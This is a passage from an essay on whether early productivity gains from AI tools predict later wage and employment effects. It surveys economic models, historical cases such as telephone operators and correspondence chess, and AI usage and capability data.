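The explanation for falling employment is less certain than the pattern itself. Autor and Thompson assume that buyers respond strongly to lower prices, which implies that an occupation shrinks because few people qualify for it. They acknowledge that clerks may instead have become so productive that firms needed fewer of them. The rise in wages is also ambiguous, because the average goes up if the lowest-paid clerks lose their jobs first, even if nobody gets a raise. The data were not precise enough to separate this effect from higher pay for those who stayed, so the 39% rise is not a measure of what a typical bookkeeper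 of 1980 gained.

Jobs in which machines take over almost everything are a bigger problem. Autor and Thompson also tried to predict employment by calculating how much the expertise required in each occupation would change if it lost all the routine tasks it had in 1977. This predicted wages well, but it didn't predict employment until they dropped four occupations that had nearly collapsed, including telephone operators. Autor and Thompson had already left out typists, bank tellers and mail carriers because all their listed tasks were routine, which left no tasks from which to calculate the remaining expertise. Their model assumes that every job keeps some tasks that only people can do, so it can't predict which jobs will lose those tasks too.

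A technology's effect on workers can reverse even within one occupation. At Amazon, inventory software first automated much of the thinking in warehouse work, and the company hired enormous numbers of people to do the rest. Amazon now intends to replace more than half a million warehouse jobs with robots over the coming decades. Autor and Thompson expect that the remaining jobs could become more technical, better paid and scarcer. If that happens, predictions extrapolated from the first phase will have been wrong about both wages and employment.

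The assistant at the support desk might handle password resets and leave disputes to people. The job would then become harder, and fewer agents would do it, at higher pay. Or the assistant might supply the refund rules that only experienced agents used to know. Newcomers could then do the job, and wages would fall. Either change could produce the same 15% gain, so a list of the tasks the software takes over would help predict wages more than a more precise estimate of the gain.

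### Losses for people already in the job

The research discussed so far tracks occupations, whose members change over time. In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023) instead followed individual workers, using US Social Security earnings records from the early 1980s onward and survey data on each person's occupation and education. This let them see what happened to people who held a job when a technology arrived, even if they later changed employer or occupation.

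They had GPT-4, a language model, sort each occupation's tasks into routine and non-routine. Then they measured how closely the text of breakthrough patents, those that were both novel and influential, resembled each group of tasks. They classified patents close to routine tasks as labor-saving and patents close to non-routine tasks as labor-augmenting. Autor and colleagues instead looked for augmentation in what an occupation produces.

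Kogan and colleagues then compared workers with similar characteristics and past earnings whose jobs differed in exposure to these patents. They allowed for changes that affected a whole industry or occupation in a given year. The table shows what happened over the next five years to workers at the 90th percentile of exposure, compared with those at the median.

| Type of technology and group of workers | Earnings growth (percentage points) | Chance of involuntary job loss (percentage points) |
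|---|---|---|
| Labor-saving, average worker | −2.5 | +1.2 |
| Labor-augmenting, average worker | −1.3 | +0.5 |
| Labor-augmenting, top 5% of pay among similar workers | −4.2 | +3.8 |

For someone earning $100,000, the 4.2 points come to roughly $4,200 a year. The records don't show layoffs, so the researchers counted a worker as having lost a job if she changed employer and her earnings fell enough to put her in the bottom fifth.

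Labor-saving technologies hurt workers about equally whatever their age, education or relative pay, while labor-augmenting ones hurt mainly older workers, white-collar workers and those who earned more than their peers. Workers in the lower half of relative pay showed no clear loss from labor-augmenting technologies. Kogan and colleagues attribute this pattern to skills tied to a particular generation of technology. An accountant who could add long columns quickly and accurately had an advantage over colleagues until they all got VisiCalc, but a new graduate who learned on the program had no such advantage to lose.

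The offsetting gains seem to have gone mostly to new hires and workers elsewhere in the industry. Kogan and colleagues found that, at the level of whole occupations within industries, labor-augmenting technologies were associated with significantly higher employment and wages, while labor-saving ones were associated with lower employment. Workers also earned more when their industry as a whole was more exposed, after allowing for their own exposure.

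The study's classification of patents is probably right on average, but a patent that resembles non-routine work doesn't necessarily complement it, and some of the patents classified as labor-augmenting may have automated what experts did. If so, automation would be enough to explain those experts' losses. Higher employment in the exposed occupations doesn't rule this out, because the number of inventory clerks also grew after computers took over their expert tasks. Wages are better evidence for the classification, because they fell for inventory clerks but rose in the occupations exposed to labor-augmenting patents.

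These losses are compatible with the claim that tools raise the demand for workers, because demand can rise for an occupation as a whole but not for many of the people in it. This matters for early gains because an experiment with a new tool measures the people who hold the job now. Autor and Thompson accept the point, writing that new kinds of expertise typically benefit different workers from those whose expertise has become obsolete, and that factory workers who lost their jobs to automation rarely became programmers.

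## The view that machines help first and replace later

Amazon hired warehouse workers for years while software did some of the thinking their jobs required, and the company later planned to replace many of them with robots. On the third view, we should expect this order. As long as a product still needs some human work, better machines make that work the scarce input and so raise its value. Once machines can do all the work, they compete with the workers they used to help. On this view, the early gains are real and demand for workers may rise with them, but even a long run of gains is weak evidence about what will happen to workers once machines can do everything the product requires.

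### A job of ten tasks

Suppose a job consists of ten tasks that each take a tenth of the worker's time, and every unit of output needs all ten. Machines take over k of the tasks at negligible cost, and the worker spends the freed time on the remaining tasks. Her output is then 10/(10 − k) times what it was. The table shows the result for a firm that starts with 100 workers.

| Tasks automated | Output per worker | Workers needed if sales stay the same | Workers needed if sales grow as fast as output per worker |
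|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 80 | 100 |
| 5 | 2 | 50 | 100 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 10 | No worker needed | 0 | 0 |

The first nine steps look the same whether progress stops at nine tasks or reaches ten. Output per worker rises at each step, and no jobs disappear if sales keep pace. The gains also get larger. Automating the first task adds 11% to output per worker, while automating the ninth, the last step before the job disappears, doubles it.

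The size of the gain indicates how much of the original work is left for people, which is a tenth after a tenfold gain and 87% after a 15% gain. But it doesn't show how hard the remaining work is to automate. The tasks left until last are probably the hardest, though automating one task may make related tasks easier to automate. A tool that speeds up every task by 15% produces the same figure, even though the worker still does all of them.

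Pay can change just as abruptly. When nine of the ten tasks are automated, the firm still can't produce anything without the worker, and each hour of her time yields ten times as much as before. If a machine can then do an hour's worth of the tenth task for $5, no firm has reason to pay her more than $5 an hour for it.

### Three models of the reversal

The economist Robin Hanson put this reversal into a growth model in the late 1990s. In the 2001 version, Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, the economy consists of a long line of jobs, ordered by how much better people are at them than computers. Each job complements all the others, but within a job a computer can simply replace a person. As computers get cheaper, the border between their jobs and human jobs moves along the line, and wages follow

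growth of wages = growth of output − growth of population + growth of the share of jobs people do.

The last term is negative whenever computers take over jobs. If computers' share of jobs rises from 10% to 15%, the human share shrinks by about 6%, which a few years of ordinary growth can offset, but a rise from 90% to 95% cuts the human share in half. Unless people's advantage over computers is unlimited in some jobs, wages eventually fall almost as fast as computer prices, which halve every two years in Hanson's example.

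The change can also be quick. Suppose people's advantage is three times as large in the job three quarters of the way along the line as in the job one quarter of the way along. Computers could then go from doing 25% of jobs to doing 75% in four years if output per person grew by 22% a year. That is far faster than output per person has grown in any large economy, so the four-year figure is an illustration of the mechanism, not a forecast.

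Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, isolates the step from nine tasks to ten. He divides a piece of work into two parts, which in the terms used so far are two tasks in a job. Without the constants that only set the units, his production function has two levels:

T = [π·T₁^ε + (1 − π)·T₂^ε]^(1/ε), with ε < 0,

Tᵢ = [πᵢ·Mᵢ^θ + (1 − πᵢ)·Hᵢ^θ]^(1/θ), with 0 < θ ≤ 1.

The first line combines the two tasks, T₁ and T₂, into the finished work T. Because ε is negative, the two tasks are complements. The second line combines machine work M and human work H to produce each task. Because θ is positive, either can take the other's place, and at θ = 1 they are perfect substitutes. The weights π and πᵢ set how much each input counts. So people and machines substitute for each other within a task, but a person doing one task and a machine doing the other complement each other.

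To illustrate the results with numbers, suppose all the weights are one half, ε = −1, θ = 1, and there are enough machines to do nine times as much work as the people.

| | Output per worker | Wage | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Machines can do only the first task | 3.6 | 3.2 | 90% |
| Machines can do both tasks | 10 | 1 | 10% |

When machines can do only the first task, everyone moves to the second, and wages more than triple. When machines can do both, output per worker almost triples again, but wages return to where they started. Adding more machines after that raises output without limit and leaves wages flat, so workers' share of output shrinks toward zero. If people and machines are imperfect substitutes within a task, wages keep growing, but more slowly than output.

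Growiec also lets people choose how much to work, and finds that they work less as full automation proceeds, which he calls technological unemployment. But the household in his model receives everything the machines produce, so its members stop working partly because they can afford to, unlike a worker who owns no machines.

His real examples are less convincing than the model. Kodak employed up to 145,300 people while photography was partly automated, and Instagram began with a team of fifteen. The bookseller Borders computerized its inventory, and he says Amazon then put books into customers' hands "without any human input". But Amazon's warehouse workers helped get those books to customers, so the shift looks more like a different division of labor than full automation.

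Wages across a whole economy can fall well before machines can do every task. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, order tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the computing power a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a complexity threshold that rises over time. In one example, tasks are strong complements and there is ten times as much capital as labor. Their equations give the following path for this case.

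| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| 85% | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 |
| 91% | 11.0 | 1.0 |

As the share of tasks done by machines rises from 80% to 90%, output per worker rises by half, but the wage falls by three quarters. Only people do the remaining tenth of tasks, but the entire workforce is now available to do them, so labor is no longer scarce.

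This example holds the stock of machines fixed. But more automation makes machines more profitable, so people build more of them, and the larger stock makes human work scarce again. Korinek and Suh describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and investment. If investment kept up perfectly, wages would rise until the last task was automated and then collapse at once, as in the ten-task job. In another of their scenarios, AI automates many tasks quickly but leaves a long tail of difficult ones. Wages collapse, then recover once the stock of machines has caught up. A fall in wages would therefore predict the long run no better than the rise before it.

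### Telephone operators

The number of telephone operators grew for decades before machines took over most of the work. Early telephone calls went through a switchboard, where an operator connected two lines by plugging a wire into a jack. An exchange with 10,000 subscribers has about 50 million possible pairs of callers, and one with 20,000 has about 200 million, so the work grew much faster than the network. By the 1920s AT&T, the dominant telephone company, was the largest employer in the United States, and operators were about half of its workforce.

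The mechanical switch that would replace telephone operators had existed since 1889, and later versions let callers make their own connections by turning a dial. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919 and converted its last manual exchange, on an island off California, in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, trace the delay to the operators' central place in the business. AT&T had designed its prices, billing and equipment around manual switching, and had to change all of them. Even then, the new switches paid off only in large markets, because their main benefit was to keep costs from rising so steeply as the network grew.

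The growth in operators' jobs helped bring about their replacement, because the more calls AT&T had to connect by hand, the more it could save with a machine. The rising number of operators was therefore not a reliable sign that their jobs were secure.

Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied what happened to the women who did this work by comparing cities that AT&T converted to dial service at different times. They collected the conversion dates from company archives and thousands of newspaper articles. Their main sample has 2,846 cities with up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched to dial service by 1940. Cities of this size usually switched all at once, so they could compare young women in successive censuses before and after the switch, using cities that had not switched as a control group.

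After a city switched, the number of women aged 16 to 25 who worked as operators fell by 50% to 80%. These jobs had made up about 2% of employment in that age group. Up to 40% of operators left each year, so the loss may have closed off an entry-level job to as many as 10% to 15% of the women in the largest cohorts.

Following individual women was harder, since many changed their names when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that amateur genealogists had linked to census records. They traced more than 27,000 operators over ten years and compared them with working women of similar age and background from the same neighborhoods. Operators in cities that switched were less likely to be operators ten years later, and less likely to be working at all. Those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. Some found other jobs at the telephone company, and others,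 especially older women, left the workforce.

Younger women who reached working age after the switch did much better. Their employment rate did not fall, and the available data show no clear drop in wages. More of them became typists and secretaries, and others took lower-paid work such as serving food. Dial switching created few of these jobs directly, because it raised productivity only slightly. Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new work for the women AT&T no longer hired, since most of the growth in secretarial jobs came from industries that had not employed secretaries before. The adjustment went less well in manufacturing cities and places hit hard by the Great Depression. American offices were also hiring many women throughout this period, so workers who lose a job in a weaker market may not find another as easily.

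The history of telephone operators shows that rising employment doesn't guarantee that jobs will last, but it doesn't show one tool first helping workers and then replacing them. The telephone and the manual switchboard created the operators' jobs, and a different machine, the dial system, replaced them. Operators did not spend years becoming more productive with an early version of that system.

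Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* (2019) describes the same sequence, in which a new technology creates jobs that later automation removes, and adds elevator operators and travel agents as examples. The United States had almost 270,000 travel agents in 1990, and more than four in five of those jobs later disappeared as people booked their own trips online. But a list of vanished jobs can't show how often this happens, because it leaves out the jobs that technology created and never removed.

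### Chess

Chess comes closer to a test, because the same kind of program went from helping players to nearly replacing them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match. The next year Kasparov took part in the first event of "advanced chess", in which each player consults a chess program, or engine, but makes the final decision on each move. In 2005 two amateurs with good engines and skill in using them won an open tournament that included grandmasters. Many people took this as evidence that a person with a machine would keep beating a machine alone.

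*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a 2013 study by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan, compared 850 performances by human-engine teams from 2005 to 2008 with 849 by engines alone, using a newer engine to evaluate the moves. Teams took 85 of the top 100 places for how often they chose the newer engine's preferred move, but their errors were slightly larger on average than those of the engines playing alone. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the teams because some of the best engine results came from games with more thinking time. Humans probably still improved the play in those years, but their contribution was already hard to measure.

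The benefit of pairing a person with an engine lasted longer in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines. In 2016 The Washington Times reported that 87% of games in the latest world championship final had ended in draws. The winner still credited his success to feeding his computer better ideas than his opponents did. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes winning a 2017 game with a surprising twelfth move, which he found himself and then confirmed with an engine.

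Then engines based on neural networks arrived. Edwards won the next world title he competed for, in a final that ran from 2020 to 2022, with two wins and fourteen draws. One of the wins came from an opponent's clerical error. According to *32nd iccf wc statistics*, a post on a chess forum, 119 of the final's 136 games were draws, about the same share as in 2016. But a single player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games, and without that player, 116 of 120 games were draws, or 97%. Edwards reports that strong events now regularly end without a single win.

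Draws are indirect evidence, because no engine competed alone in these finals, and if perfect play leads to a draw, a person can't improve on it. But an engine playing alone won a 2017 freestyle tournament, in which the best human-engine team came third. People therefore seem to have improved on engines' play for ten to twenty-five years after Deep Blue's win, depending on how much time they had to think.

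An early gain measures how much a tool adds to a person's work, but whether the person remains useful depends on how much she adds to the tool's. In chess, the help engines give people has only grown, and an amateur with an engine now plays better than any champion without one, but people now add almost nothing to an engine's play. An experiment at the support desk that compares agents with and without the assistant measures how much the assistant adds. To measure how much the agents add, the company would have to compare agents using the assistant with the assistant alone.

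### Horses

Hanson mentions a harsher comparison, made by researchers who expected computers to do to people what transport technology did to horses. Carriages complemented horses before cars replaced them. A horse can move more people by pulling a carriage than by carrying them on its back, so carriages at first raised output per horse. Cars then took over the pulling, which was most of the work horses did in transport.

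The comparison shows that no economic law guarantees work for a factor of production that was once essential. But horses differ from workers in several ways. Horses offered mainly muscle and could not learn the new jobs that cars created, such as repair work, while people can do many kinds of work and move between them, as the young women in the dial cities did. Owners also decided how many horses to keep and could stop breeding them when feed cost more than the work was worth. Workers are also customers and voters, and they can restrict or tax a technology.

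Unlike horses, people can also own the machines. In Hanson's model, wages may fall below what a person needs to live on while average human income rises rapidly, provided people keep a constant fraction of all capital. This does little to help someone whose only income is a wage, but it means the outcome depends on who owns the machines as well as on what the machines can do.

### Work that stays with people

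The main reply to this view is that machines may never reach the tenth task. Korinek and Suh show that if tasks have no maximum complexity, some always remain for people. Wages can still fall, because the remaining tasks can become so few that labor is no longer scarce. Wages rise forever only if the distribution of task complexity has a thick enough upper tail. In their business-as-usual scenario, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks in each period, and wages grow about as they have over the past century. But the human brain has finite computing power, which suggests that the complexity of human tasks is also limited. If there is a limit and machines pass it, wages collapse however much people save and invest.

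New tasks may help workers less than the second view predicts. Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs mostly recombine old abilities. For example, writing prompts for an AI system is a new occupation, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, and reading and judging the result. A machine that can already do each of these could do the new job as soon as that job exists. In the past, new work gave people an advantage because machines had only a few of the necessary abilities. Whether it continues to do so depends on how general the machines become.

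Some work may also stay with people because customers want a person to do it. Grandmasters still draw audiences although a chess engine on a phone can beat them. Korinek and Suh give priests and judges as examples of "nostalgic jobs", which society may reserve for people even when machines could do them. With enough such jobs, wages keep growing even when full automation is technically possible. Brookings suggested that a similar preference was one reason bank tellers had survived cash machines, though customers could already do much of their banking by phone.

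How much this preference protects workers depends on how much people spend on it. In one of Hanson's examples, work that only people can do receives 5% of all income, whereas labor as a whole used to receive 25%. Wages then rise with output again, but start 80% lower relative to output per person. Output doubles every 27 months in that example, so wages would take about five and a half years to return to their earlier level. At the growth rates of today's rich countries, they would take several decades.

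These replies are stronger for the economy as a whole than for any one job. After dial switching, operators still had to handle long-distance calls, emergencies and requests for information. AT&T kept some operators for this, usually older and more experienced ones, but most of the jobs disappeared. Suppose a fifth of the cases at the support desk always need a person and take twice as long as the average case. With the drafting assistant, about 35 agents can handle them (20 × 2/1.15), so keeping all 100 would require about 2.9 times as many cases.

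## The view that firms and developers choose the outcome

The same model can draft replies for the support desk's agents to check, or it can send replies straight to customers. The company chooses between these uses, and the model's developer decides which to improve first. On this view, their decisions depend on wages, taxes, habits and the cost of making software reliable, so an early gain for workers predicts replacement only while those factors stay the same.

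### The Turing Trap

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing a machine's intelligence by asking whether people could tell its answers from a human's. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, argues that imitating people has been a goal of AI research ever since, and that too much of it is bad for workers. A machine that copies what people do can replace them, whereas one that does what they can't do makes them more productive and leaves them indispensable, so they can insist on a share of what they help to produce. Workers who can be replaced depend on whoever controls the machines. They are trapped in that position because, even if a government redistributed the income to them, they would have little power to stop a later government from taking it away.

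Brynjolfsson also thinks that imitation creates less value, because most of what makes people better off today is new goods and services. If engineers in ancient Greece had automated every job of their time, from herding sheep to bloodletting, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and pottery, but no modern medicine.

He gives several reasons why people choose imitation anyway. Researchers like it because a human ability proves that a task is possible. Managers like it because they can give one task to a machine, leave the rest of the business alone and measure the saving. Reorganizing the business is harder but can pay more. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles. The companies had made few layoffs but were hiring less, so reorganization doesn't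 necessarily protect jobs.

The third reason is tax. In 2021 the top US federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains, and a firm with no employees pays no payroll tax. Suppose taxes add 25% to the cost of an agent's work and 5% to the cost of software. If some work costs $100 before tax with an agent and $110 with software, the company pays $125 for the agent and $115.50 for the software. It chooses the software, even though that uses more resources.

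Brynjolfsson doesn't estimate how much less automation there would be under equal taxes. He says that augmentation mattered far more than automation for most of the past two centuries, when the market value of an hour's work rose more than tenfold. Inventors and managers presumably were tempted to imitate human workers then too, so that temptation alone can't explain why the future should be worse. He answers that today's technologies are different, so his forecast depends on what machines can do as well as on what people choose.

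It can also be hard to tell which choice a company has made. Brynjolfsson praises Amazon for reinventing the bookstore instead of putting robots at the cash registers, while Growiec uses Amazon's bookselling as an example of full automation.

### The direction of innovation

Acemoglu and Restrepo gave this view a formal basis in *The Race Between Man and Machine* (2018). In their growth model, research can produce two kinds of invention. One lets machines do an existing task, and the other creates a new task that people do better than machines. Research goes to whichever kind is more profitable, and profits depend on wages. If automation outpaces the creation of new tasks, wages fall relative to the cost of machines. Replacing a worker then saves less, and new tasks become cheaper to staff, so research shifts toward creating them. Under some conditions this keeps labor's share of income stable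 in the long run. But if machines are cheap enough, automation remains more profitable until machines do every task.

Firms choose in this model, but anyone who knows the prices can predict their choice. That choice may not be good for society. Suppose a support agent earns $30 an hour, could earn $20 elsewhere, and does work that software could do for $25 an hour. The company saves $5 an hour by replacing her. But the economy spends $25 on software to free an hour of labor worth only $20 elsewhere, so it loses $5. Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that firms automate too much when workers earn more than they could elsewhere.

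An early gain can weaken or strengthen the incentive to automate. As the task model showed, it lowers the labor cost of each case, so a machine must cost less to be worth adopting. But if cheaper service doubles the number of cases, a developer can spread the cost of an automatic system over twice as many. Similarly, growth in telephone calls at AT&T increased the savings from replacing operators.

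Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson want developers to build "pro-worker" AI, meaning AI that makes human expertise more valuable. This is a stricter test than whether AI assists people. A tool that drafts replies for support agents could fail it even if an agent approves every reply, because only technologies that create new tasks reliably raise the value of expertise. A system that let the support desk offer a new service, such as advising customers on how to set up their equipment, would be more likely to pass.

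Governments could encourage such systems with tax breaks or research funding. *Closer to Language than Steam* (2025), a paper on AI and productivity, gives the example of tools that help teachers tailor lessons to each student. But officials would have to recognize a complementary technology before knowing its effects. Brynjolfsson admits this can be difficult, and he prefers broad training and tax incentives to rules about particular technologies.

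Individual firms have less freedom than governments or developers. If a competitor closes most of its cases without human agents and cuts its prices, a company that prefers to keep its agents may have to do the same or lose customers.

### Automation that helps other workers

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb dispute the idea that developers should avoid building machines that imitate people. In *The Turing Transformation*, they argue that automating one person's task can raise the value of many other people's skills. If a job includes a task that few people can do, a machine that does the task opens the job to everyone who lacks only that skill.

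Software that could diagnose common illnesses as well as a doctor would automate part of the doctor's work, but it could also let nurses treat patients who now have to wait for a doctor. More people could do well-paid medical work, and the pay gap between nurses and doctors might narrow. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that researchers and policymakers should judge AI by its results, not by whether its developers set out to copy a human ability.

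Ride-hailing supports part of this argument, because it let many more people drive for a living. But drivers' relative earnings fell, and Brynjolfsson's concern about bargaining power applies to the new drivers too, since almost anyone with a car can replace them. The two sides could agree on these facts and still disagree about whether the technology was good for workers, because one emphasizes access to work and the other bargaining power.

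Agrawal and colleagues' argument also requires that some of the work remain for people. Software that diagnoses illness helps a nurse because someone still has to treat the patient, but a driverless taxi leaves no driving for a person to do.

### The cost of accuracy

Firms also have to decide how reliable to make their software. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, treat automation as a choice of accuracy. If people make Y decisions in a given period, each decision takes time τ and the wage is w, then the work costs wτY without AI. With AI of accuracy a, it costs

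C(a) = [(1 − δ) + δ(1 − r(a))]·wτY + κ(a, Y).

Here δ is the share of the work that AI could take over, r(a) is the share of that work on which AI with accuracy a saves labor, and κ is the cost of building and running the system. The firm picks the accuracy that minimizes the total cost. Full automation means r = 1, and partial automation means r is between 0 and 1.

Li and colleagues estimate r using entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Psychologists found in the 1950s that the time people take to choose rises in proportion to the entropy of the choice. For example, a radiologist who must choose among 16 equally likely diagnoses faces 4 bits of uncertainty. Software that narrows them down to two leaves 1 bit, which cuts the time needed to choose by about three quarters.

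To estimate κ, they trained computer-vision models with different amounts of data, numbers of training steps and model sizes. Accuracy improved predictably with each of these, but every further improvement cost more than the last. A firm should therefore stop when another dollar spent on accuracy saves less than a dollar in wages, which may happen well before full automation.

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose the support desk's 100 agents cost $6 million a year, and halving the share of work left to people always quadruples the cost of the software.

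| Work left to people | Agents | Agents' pay ($ million) | Software ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 6.00 | 0 | 6.00 |
| 50% | 50 | 3.00 | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| 25% | 25 | 1.50 | 0.20 | 1.70 |
| 12.5% | 12.5 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.55 |
| 6.25% | 6.25 | 0.38 | 3.20 | 3.58 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.06 | 125.00 | 125.06 |

Of these options, the company does best by keeping 12 or 13 agents. Cutting to one agent would save about $0.7 million in pay but add more than $124 million in software costs.

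Now suppose 1,000 companies share the cost of the software. The most accurate system then costs each of them $125,000 a year, and the cheapest option becomes cutting 99 of the 100 jobs and keeping one agent, which still counts as partial automation.

Li and colleagues applied their model to 420 tasks in 263 US occupations that computer vision could affect. They surveyed 3,778 experts, partly to learn how accurately each task must be done, and used the language model GPT-4o to break the tasks into smaller decisions. They found that if each firm builds its own system, automation would be worthwhile for about 11% of the pay for these tasks, mostly through partial automation. This is about half the 23% that Acemoglu took from an earlier study by several of the same researchers. If one system can serve all firms that do a task, the percentage rises substantially, and firms that adopt it typically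 automate most of the task.

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run rather than a stage on the way to full automation. The cost curve supports this, but it doesn't show how many workers would keep their jobs. The model can't be used to forecast employment because it holds wages, output and the set of tasks fixed. It also leaves out any benefit from software that is more accurate than people, which would give firms another reason to automate.

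The estimates may also understate the incentive to use language models. Li and colleagues expect the same diminishing returns with language models, but developers already spread most of the training cost over many customers. In this respect, a language model is closer to the shared system than to one that a single firm builds for itself.

Firms can also automate part of the work by dividing cases between AI and people. Li and colleagues cite a study by Agarwal and others, which found that giving AI the cases it is confident about and people the rest works better than showing people the AI's prediction for every case. An experiment with a drafting assistant measures the early gain from showing workers the AI's output, but a company that wants to cut costs may divide the cases instead.

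### From assistance to delegation

Records of how people use AI show some of these choices. Anthropic has published these records in its Economic Index since early 2025. Claude itself sorts a sample of conversations into the five patterns described earlier, two of which count as automation and three as augmentation.

The table gives the shares by the month of the sample, separately for chat and for requests that other software sends through the API.

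| Sample | Chat, augmentation | Chat, automation | API, automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | Not yet tracked |
| March 2025 | Larger share | Smaller share | Not yet tracked |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | About 75% |
| February 2026 | 53% | 44% | Fell sharply |

Most of the chat figures come from the January 2026 *Anthropic Economic Index report*. The February 2026 figures and the March 2025 comparison come from *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), an outside summary of the March 2026 release. The August 2025 API figure is from Appel and colleagues. Anthropic originally reported the first chat split as 57% and 43%, probably because it left out the few percent of conversations that fit none of the patterns.

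Chat use has not moved steadily toward delegation. The automated share rose by 8 percentage points between January and August 2025, then fell by 5 points by February 2026. Between August and November, Anthropic switched to a newer model for classifying conversations, which could explain part of the later change, though it says such switches usually have modest effects. The mix of users also changed in February 2026, when Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements brought in many new users, and the share of personal conversations rose from 35% to 42%.

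Chat can look less automated because coding has been moving to the API. According to the March 2026 *Anthropic Economic Index report*, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now accounts for a large share of the API sample. If a programmer stops pasting errors into a chat window and gives the whole job to an agent, the automated share of chat falls even though she is delegating more. Measuring the overall trend would require combining the products and weighting each by the amount of work done in it.

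The API figures are harder to interpret. Anthropic analyzes each request and its response separately, so it can't see whether a person later corrected the result. Claude Code also splits a single job into many small requests. Anthropic reported that the automated share of API use fell sharply in February while the augmented share rose only slightly. The share of records in neither category must therefore have grown, so the drop doesn't show that businesses had brought people back into the work.

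Businesses also delegate tasks that Claude often fails at. In November 2025, Claude rated its own work successful in 49% of API records and 67% of chat conversations. Chat users can correct mistakes as they go, which probably explains part of the gap. But the gap is also consistent with firms weighing reliability against the cost of a person's time, rather than simply waiting until the software is reliable.

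In the February data, people who had used Claude for at least six months handed over the task in 29% of their chat conversations, compared with 38% for newer users. The longer-term users may have learned that working with Claude gives better results. They may also have been different kinds of users from the start, or have moved the tasks they delegate to Claude Code.

The latest release, from June 2026, offers better evidence that how people use AI depends on more than its capabilities. Anthropic had Claude rate how much freedom users gave it to make decisions, on a scale from 1 to 5. Ratings averaged 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, another Anthropic product. About two thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more when producing the same kind of output. For example, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth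 in chat or Cowork, but only one human prompt in Claude Code.

The gap remained, at 0.26 points, when Anthropic compared only sessions that used its Sonnet models. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. That supports the fourth view, because developers design the product. But people also choose which product to use, and those who want to hand over a task may pick Claude Code. Anthropic had earlier found that people in lower-income countries use Claude in more automated ways, even after adjusting for differences in their tasks.

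Delegation has gone much further inside Anthropic. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August 2026 AI agents that employees used interactively were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so they built tools to monitor the agents instead. An AI developer is not a typical employer, but its experience suggests that checking every result takes too much time once agents produce enough of them. A company that begins with a person checking each reply can later stop for this reason.

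### What AI can do alone

Usage data can't show how much people could delegate if they wanted to. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, comes closer to measuring this. It tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. At the support desk, the corresponding figure would be the share of cases the software can close alone.

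The best agent in October 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top score rose more than sixteenfold in just over a year. From November 2025 to February 2026, the part of that period covered by the chat figures, the automated share of chat fell by one point. The two measures cover different work and mostly different months, so we can't conclude from them that people ignored the new capabilities, but a change in one is clearly a poor substitute for measuring the other.

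A client can't tell from a high score whether delegating is worthwhile, because the client doesn't know in advance which projects will fail. Suppose a project takes a professional ten hours, checking an agent's attempt takes one hour, and a failed attempt is worthless. Leaving aside the cost of the AI, trying the agent first saves labor only if it succeeds more than 10% of the time. At a 2.5% success rate, the client needs 10.75 hours of human work per project on average, compared with ten without the agent. At 41.3%, the client needs about 6.9 hours. A client could therefore have good reason to start delegating within a year even if wages, taxes and checking time all stayed the same.

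## How the tasks in a job depend on one another

The client in this example hands over a whole project and gets back work that is either usable or worthless. Most people hand over only some of the tasks in a job and do the rest themselves, so what AI adds depends on how the tasks affect one another. If the tasks were independent, a forecaster could add up the gains from each one, and a small early gain would imply a small later effect unless AI improved a great deal.

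The ten-task job was already an exception to this rule, because automating the ninth task raised output far more than automating the first. But that calculation assumed that the worker does each remaining task exactly as before. She may do it better because she has more time, or worse because she knows the material less well. The firm may also rearrange the work so that AI does several tasks in a row before anyone looks at the result. Economists have now modeled each of these possibilities.

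### More time for the remaining tasks

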